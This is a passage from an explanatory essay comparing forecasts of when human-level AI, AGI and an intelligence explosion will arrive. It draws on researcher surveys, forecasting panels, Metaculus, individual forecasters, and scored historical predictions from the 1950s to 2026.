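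The history of the surveys also suggests that researchers have limited foresight. They moved their estimated date for HLMI 13 years earlier only after ChatGPT had surprised the public, so many of them were probably reacting to the same news as everyone else. In Walsh's 2017 survey, 200 AI experts gave a median of 2061 for human-level AI, while 548 non-experts gave 2039. The non-experts' date now looks at least as reasonable, though they may just have been lucky. A better test is to question experts and practised forecasters side by side, as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

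People who work closest to the leading models expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

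Like the people at the AGI conferences, Anthropic's staff are better informed than most and more likely to be optimistic. They see new systems early and use them all day, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that powerful AI is coming, and many of them stand to gain financially if it does.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

AI Impacts asked some respondents about the second step in the singularity, the acceleration that follows human-level AI. Each of them received one of three versions of the question.

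One version of the question described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technical progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who judged it, 29% thought the argument more likely than not to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely.

The other two versions told respondents to assume that HLMI exists and asked for probabilities.

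| Median probability | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Most respondents therefore expect a large but not sudden acceleration, and they consider it more likely than vastly superior machines. That is reasonable, because huge numbers of human-level machines could greatly speed up research. The 60% figure probably overstates how many expect superintelligence, since AI Impacts counted machines as "vastly better" even if they were only vastly cheaper.

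These medians have hardly changed since 2016. The only difference is that the median probability of vastly better machines within 30 years was 50% then and is 60% now. Researchers in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than before, but they were no more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Combining these answers with the dates gives a rough probability of just under 50% for the singularity by the end of 2076. The average respondent gave HLMI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2046, which leaves 30 years for a dramatic speed-up. Multiplying that 50% by the 80% chance of a speed-up within 30 years gives 40%. The average respondent also gave a further 17% chance that HLMI arrives between 2046 and 2076. If the chance of a speed-up rises steadily from 20% after 2 years to 80% after 30, it averages about one half for these later arrivals, which adds 8 or 9 percentage points.

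The same calculation with full automation instead of HLMI gives about 22%. Both figures come from multiplying answers from different people, which is correct only if opinions about the date and the aftermath are unrelated. If those who expect HLMI early also tend to expect a fast acceleration, the figures should be somewhat higher. They should also be higher if a speed-up smaller than tenfold would be enough for a singularity.

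## Forecasting panels, prediction markets and individual forecasters

Few of the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys have any record as forecasters, and most answer only once. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel instead questions the same people every month, including some who have made accurate forecasts in the past. Other forecasters post estimates on public websites or publish them independently. By late 2026, their estimates of when AGI, or something beyond it, would arrive ranged from 2027 to never.

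### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025, its first year, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. About a quarter of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records from earlier forecasting tournaments, and to 1,400 members of the public.

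In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI. By this it meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition leaves out the physical work that HLMI includes, but one stubborn occupation is enough to delay it. (A footnote to the results words it differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

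The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, experts put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures gives 0.8 × 0.75, or a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. If the remaining quarter of the conditional probability is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance by the end of 2076 is about 66%. Both results are approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers, and the product of two medians may differ from the median of the experts' individual products.

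| | AGI before 2100 | By 2065, if before 2100 | By 2065 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Expert B | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Expert C | 50% | 75% | 38% |
| Median | 80% | 75% | 38% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 60%, but the median expert's own overall figure is 38%. With other answers, the product could be much closer to the median overall figure or fall below it, so the 60% is only a rough guide.

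Panellists gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, not the probability that it will exist. The institute can therefore settle the question without a perfect test for AGI, but panellists have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. The panel might recognise AGI some years late, or argue over whether the last few occupations matter. Such a delay could make a forecast for 2030 wrong but makes little difference to one for 2076.

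Answers about other people's opinions are easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal and another reader objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would give it no chance of coming first among the three options. The institute corrected its report. The AGI question doesn't have this problem because it asks for the chance of a majority.

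The panel's question closest to the singularity as a whole uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, while level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. Superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level had risen by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

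### The 2022 tournament

The institute had tried a more elaborate method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The institute rewarded accuracy and reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

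Hadshar and her colleagues report the results on AI. Superforecasters put the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists at 1% by 2030 and 75% by 2100, while experts put it at 3% and 85%. Asked when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test along with tests of knowledge, programming and learning a video game, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and experts 2046. The superforecasters' forecast was 14 years later than the experts' in 2022 and three years earlier in 2026, although the definitions changed in between.

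The same forecasters thought explosive economic growth far less likely than AGI. The median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. If such growth requires AGI, this implies only about a 4% chance of it even if AGI arrives. The experts' figure was 19%, which implies a little over 20%. Technical change could speed up greatly without output growing that fast, but these forecasters were much more sceptical about the aftermath of AGI than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, who mostly expected a dramatic acceleration within 30 years.

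### Metaculus and the prediction markets

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts, which anyone can post. Its main AGI question is when developers will announce a "general AI" system. As Metaculus defines it, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it. It must also have general robotic abilities, such as assembling a complicated model car, and do very well on tests of knowledge and programming.

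| Date of forecast | Median for general AI | 25% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | — | — |
| October 2022 | 2040 | — | — |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 | April 2038 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | — | — |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 | June 2041 |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 | October 2036 |

The 2020 figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the 2022 figure from Hadshar and her colleagues, and the March 2026 figure from Longterm Wiki. The others come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and later readings of that question. The median date became almost three years later between February 2025 and June 2026, but most of that change had reversed by the latest reading. None of these forecasts reflects METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

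80,000 Hours points out that the definition is both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could transform scientific research and still fail the test. Another system could pass without being able to manage a long project or have an original scientific idea. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter article, says that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI.

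Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which needs no robotic skills. The median answer to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026 at the end of 2024, and September 2027 in the latest reading. Forecasters expect the first superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be January 2030, ten months before their date for general AI. This order is odd, since a superintelligence should be able to work out how to build a model car. One explanation is that the general AI question requires a robot. Another is that only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

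People on Metaculus compete for points, whereas traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as a probability because anyone who thinks it is wrong can profit by correcting it. Over fifty years, that incentive almost disappears. Suppose a share pays $1 if there is no AGI by the end of 2076 and costs 20 cents, and a trader is sure the true chance is 40%. She expects to double her money, but over fifty years that is only 1.4% a year. A government bond would earn her more, so the price stays wrong. A trader who bets on early AGI has a shorter wait, but, as with the bond markets, her winnings might arrive when she has the least use for money.

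Unclear rules also make market prices harder to interpret. *AGI When?*, a play-money market on Manifold, offered years only up to 2049. One trader who had bet everything on "after 2025" realised that he might lose it all if AGI arrived in 2051. Others assumed that 2049 would count as "2049 or later". The price therefore depended partly on guesses about how Manifold would settle the bets.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that markets and Metaculus cover few questions and that disputes over wording spoil many of them. He expects AI forecasters to solve this, because they now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions and can answer any number of them. But he notes that researchers don't yet know how far this skill extends to other kinds of question. No forecaster, human or AI, has a record on fifty-year forecasts of AI.

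### Individual forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, after METR's assessment, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). His main reason is that AI companies are automating their own research, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of work that goes into the next models. He is calling for a pause, and an early date strengthens his case, but he may equally want a pause because he expects superintelligence soon.

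In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought it was at least most of a decade away. He cites METR's assessment and figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

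Mathematics persuaded Patel even more. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that AI is good at proofs but has shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs those abilities, because an AI company is satisfied if a new training recipe works, while a mathematician wants to understand why something is true. He thinks persistent researchers could find many useful recipes by combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, which a friend at an AI company believes researchers could have invented two years earlier.

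The comparison is useful but limited, because checking a proof takes a computer little work, while testing a training recipe may take a large model and a lot of compute. One reader who uses AI at work all day told Patel that he saw nothing like this progress. Patel (2026) agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that present models can't automate white-collar work in general, because they lack basic abilities to learn. His forecast depends on automated researchers giving models those abilities.

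Ajeya Cotra prefers to divide the automation of AI research into stages. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra 2026) defines "adequacy" as the point when AI could make at least some progress without people. At "parity", losing the AI would slow research more than losing all the people would. At "supremacy", research would go faster without people. In April she expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later, around 2030. She works at METR, so she knows its methods and staff well, but she formed these views before its assessment of Anthropic.

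Zvi Mowshowitz writes about AI for a living and has no special access. He thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance is clearly mistaken, but he worries that others now treat it as the expected outcome. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The question is fair, because a forecaster who changes a timeline by years after a single report was probably giving too little weight to earlier evidence.

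Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that makes simulated work for training AI, so he stands to gain from excitement about automation. He still gives a later date than Kokotajlo, who wants companies to stop. Tadepalli, who disputes the AI Futures Project's November dates, at first endorsed METR's findings but then decided that people were updating too quickly.

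Heads of AI companies have mostly predicted AGI by the early 2030s. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before the American presidential term ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious that August, predicting five to ten years. These executives see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to spend, but they also need investors to believe in the technology. 80,000 Hours suggests expecting progress to take longer than they predict, but maybe only by a few years. Todd finds that the company heads were only a little too optimistic about recent progress.

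A few people expect AGI never to arrive. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no mathematical model can capture a complex system like the mind, so no computer can reproduce it. But a machine need not model a mathematician's brain to prove theorems, and AI now proves some that mathematicians couldn't. More moderate sceptics in the 2022 tournament argued that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough beyond deep learning, which is compatible with AGI arriving several decades from now. Sceptics, too, have reputations to protect, and a forecast of "never" has no deadline that could pass and prove it wrong.

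### Why the dates differ by decades

The table below compares the groups over three periods. The 2076 figures assume that the probability rises steadily between the dates the forecasters gave.

| Forecasters | What counts as AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By the end of 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 21% | 49% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 3% | 46% | 66% |
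| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes a very demanding Turing test | 31% | 63% | 72% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | — | 40% | 66% |
| Metaculus, late 2026 | AI passes four tests, one of them robotic | About 50% | Over 75% | Over 75% |

The groups disagree far more about 2030 than about 2076. Much of the remaining gap comes from definitions. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked its superforecasters about a stricter kind of AGI, cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely or to transform the world as much as that would. They gave it a 13% chance by 2070, whereas those who had answered the Bostrom question had given the outcome in that question a 21% chance by 2050. Cotra says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

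Forecasters also differ in how much weight they give to recent progress, and one team in the tournament traced its internal disagreement to this. Members who forecast early dates extended the trend of the previous year or two, while the others remembered 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed because of unforeseen obstacles. A forecaster who follows recent trends will revise their dates quickly when AI progress speeds up, as Patel did, but will also be misled more often by a temporary spurt.

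Private information seems to explain less. Company heads know things the public doesn't, but their dates are close to the Metaculus median of November 2030, and most Metaculus forecasters have only public evidence. Profession also explains little. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on its panel in 2025, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so that chance would produce.

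Who chooses to answer matters more. Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI, and so does Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied the subject closely. Samotsvety gave AGI by 2030 about thirty times the probability that the tournament's superforecasters had given it less than three months earlier, though the superforecasters also had excellent records. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and the definitions differed, but neither seems enough to explain so large a gap. Samotsvety's members may have learned something from studying AI that the others missed, or they may have studied it because they already expected AGI soon. Their forecasts alone can't show which.

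## How earlier forecasts turned out

One way to choose between forecasters who disagree is to check their past predictions. People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. In recent years, forecasters answering narrower questions about AI over a year or two have mostly underestimated progress.

### The first optimists

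In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, examined Simon's best-known claim, from 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some services and some kinds of problem-solving, so he may have meant something less than human-level AI.

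Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is credible because the article contains plain errors (its author calls Alan Turing "Ronald").

In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", and in 1962 he named 1978. In the 1965 paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved from 1979 to 1994, and the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

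Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. He suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. In 1963 he pointed out that simulated networks of nerve cells had at most a few thousand cells, while he estimated that the brain had about ten billion. Computers were far too small for the job then, but that obstacle has since gone, which is one reason not to assume that today's forecasters are wrong by as much as Simon and Good were.

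Muehlhauser found that most researchers had become cautious by the mid-1970s, so it is a myth that experts have kept promising human-level AI in twenty years. The collection of forecasts he studied includes only three from between 1971 and 1992, all based on growth in computing power. Excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job.

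Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is four years away.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

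Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their timelines were similar to those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that new predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

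Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of predictions by experts and non-experts turned out to be mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for how each prediction was justified, and counted anything based on "expert authority" as a prediction by an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

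Armstrong then redid the analysis with the forecasters sorted by field.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do differ, though the data are sparse. As in the surveys, AGI researchers expect it soonest.

The similarity between failed predictions and the rest is also weak evidence, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out. Only predictions for dates before 2012, such as one made in 1995 for 2005, could have failed by then, so the failed ones mostly forecast short waits, whatever the quality of the rest. A fairer test compares all the early predictions with all the later ones. Predictions made before 2000 forecast similar waits to those made after, but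 the six oldest, from before 1980, all forecast waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%.

Repeating a forecast of "twenty years" can be reasonable. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will give a median of twenty years today and, if it hasn't arrived, the same median next year. But each year without it is some evidence against this estimate. If the chance had been 3.4% every year since 1960, the world would have had only a one in ten chance of reaching 2026 without human-level AI.

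The database's more basic weakness is that it mostly records people who wanted to make a prediction. After AI Impacts cleaned the data, 65 predictions were left. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the dates in public statements are roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. The old record is good evidence that people who volunteer dates tend to choose ones that are too early, but it is weaker evidence about researchers in general.

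### Forecasts for 2025

Newer forecasts are easier to score because they concern specific measurements. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made predictions around the end of 2024 for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and followed AI closely. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
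|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is the human standard) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
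| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores were good, with errors in both directions, but the revenue forecasts were much too low. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure in the questionnaire was a few months old, but even tripling the true figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. People who expected AI to transform the world within a few years still underestimated how much customers would pay for it, and they overestimated how much the public would worry.

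### Forecasts for 2026

The next year's progress surprised almost everyone. In October 2026 Todd compared actual results with his own forecasts and those of experts, superforecasters and the public. Most of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best model reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the panel's early rounds, only 23% of experts had expected models to exhaust the test by the end of 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in all three groups, but models had already reached 53% a year earlier.

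In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon (the length of task a model completes four times in five) would be by the end of the year, and it reported the answers by group.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
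| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | — | $90 billion | — | $225 billion (all leading companies) | $100 billion by July |

The panel apparently extended an older, slower trend after better data had become available, which is probably why the horizon forecasts went wrong. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. If it doubled every seven months, as it had since 2019, it would reach 3.4 hours by 31 December, exactly the experts' median. At METR's newer estimate of a doubling every 131 days, it would reach 5.8 hours, close to Todd's answer.

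Todd gives a similar explanation for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged how test scores increase. He describes a steady curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a test with very low scores can be close to solved.

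In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company heads were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when the heads promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked well. But the experts' advantage over superforecasters may not be general. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, which covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and found superforecasters and experts equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress.

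Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for such errors. She came third among the 421 forecasters of 2025. In January 2026 she predicted that METR's 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. In March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. By November the best horizon on METR's new tasks was about 40 hours, so she seems to have guessed too low at first and then overcorrected.

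### The mathematics surprise

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, researchers gave 2054 as their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI solved one Millennium problem less than two years later, in September 2026, and a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

If those researchers thought the yearly chance was constant, a median of thirty years implies that they gave less than a 5% chance of a solution by the end of 2026. More recent forecasts were closer, but still too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although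 only 17 people had answered and the question requires that the AI work independently and that the solution be published in a journal. Todd gave the event a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem as an example when distinguishing "grind", where steady work brings steady progress, from "insight", where success depends on an idea nobody has had. Project managers can forecast grind fairly well, but the two doubted that anyone could say when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. They were right about the difficulty, but the insight came much sooner than specialists expected.

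### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* contains enough figures to be scored while it is still in progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each figure by dividing the time the scenario allowed for a change by the time it actually took. A change predicted to take six months that took nine has a pace of 0.67. Overall, they found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

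The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, up from 72% when the scenario was written. The scenario had predicted 85%. Growth in METR's 80% horizon was either on schedule or a third slower than predicted, depending on whether it is compared with the intended curve or the one published by mistake. The average also depends on how the figures are combined, and is 75% when taken over individual predictions instead of categories.

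By July 2026, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%. Todd, citing the group's August update, puts the range at 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate at that time was about $65 billion a year.

In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. If events moved at 70% of the scenario's pace throughout, those dates would shift to about October 2027 and March 2029. At 90%, they would shift to about March 2027 and May 2028. That is an impressive result so far for such an extreme scenario, but the predictions scored to date cover only the approach to automated research. The boldest claim, that superintelligence follows within a year, can't be scored yet. The scoring is also a self-assessment, though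 the spreadsheet is public.

### Forecasts that came too early

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five, four of them as misses. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

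The best-known failed forecast is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The Ledger judged Hinton's claim by employment, although it was about ability. Even if he had been right about reading scans, hospitals would still have needed people for the rest of the job, and following his advice would have made the shortage worse.

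The other three misses had deadlines in 2025. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. Musk's forecast was wrong. Amodei's looks more like bad timing, since AI began writing most of the code at the leading AI companies in 2026. Whether Altman's counts as a miss depends on who is judging. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered their own, similar prediction, that coding AIs would work more like employees in 2025, "fairly accurate".

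Researchers have also predicted some advances too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it did in 2021. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could when the article appeared. An analysis published by Coefficient Giving found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

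Most forecasters, like Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that it has had no large effect. Software abilities and the revenue of AI companies have grown faster than expected, but robots, jobs and output have changed about as slowly as cautious forecasters predicted, or more slowly.

### From test scores to 2076

A reviewer can make forecasters look too cautious or too bold by choosing which forecasts to score. Todd drew mostly on tests of mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. The Ledger collects famous predictions, which are rarely moderate. The 2022 tournament is better evidence than either because the institute wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. It supports Todd's view that forecasters have underestimated AI.

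Even so, recent forecasts of FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's horizon were all too low largely because progress sped up after 2024 and stayed fast. Since the three errors mostly share this cause, they are closer to one error than to three independent ones.

It is also unclear how much an unexpected benchmark result should change a forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted the results of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Some people who think superhuman AI is further off still expect scores to rise. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, for instance, disagree mainly about how much a high benchmark score means.

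Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the present kind of progress will lead to superhuman AI, with a median date of 2060 if it does. If she learns that progress is twice as fast as she thought, she should move that date to about 2043. Her probability of superhuman AI by 2076 will rise towards 70%, but it can't go higher unless she also becomes more confident that this kind of progress is enough. Success at work that nobody trained the models to do, such as an original proof, is better evidence of that than test scores, which bear on it only indirectly.

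Forecasters of every kind also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% certain would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. He found overconfidence on every question. Anyone with a median of 2030 for the singularity and almost no probability after 2050 should probably spread their estimate more widely, which would leave some probability after 2076. People who are nearly certain it won't happen this century should probably be less sure too.

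Michie's 1972 survey is the closest thing to a fifty-year forecast that anyone can check. Most of the computer scientists surveyed expected machines to match adult human intelligence by 2022. They were wrong, although ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of that year. By Muehlhauser's figures, 42% expected a longer wait, and they may turn out to have been right by only a few years.
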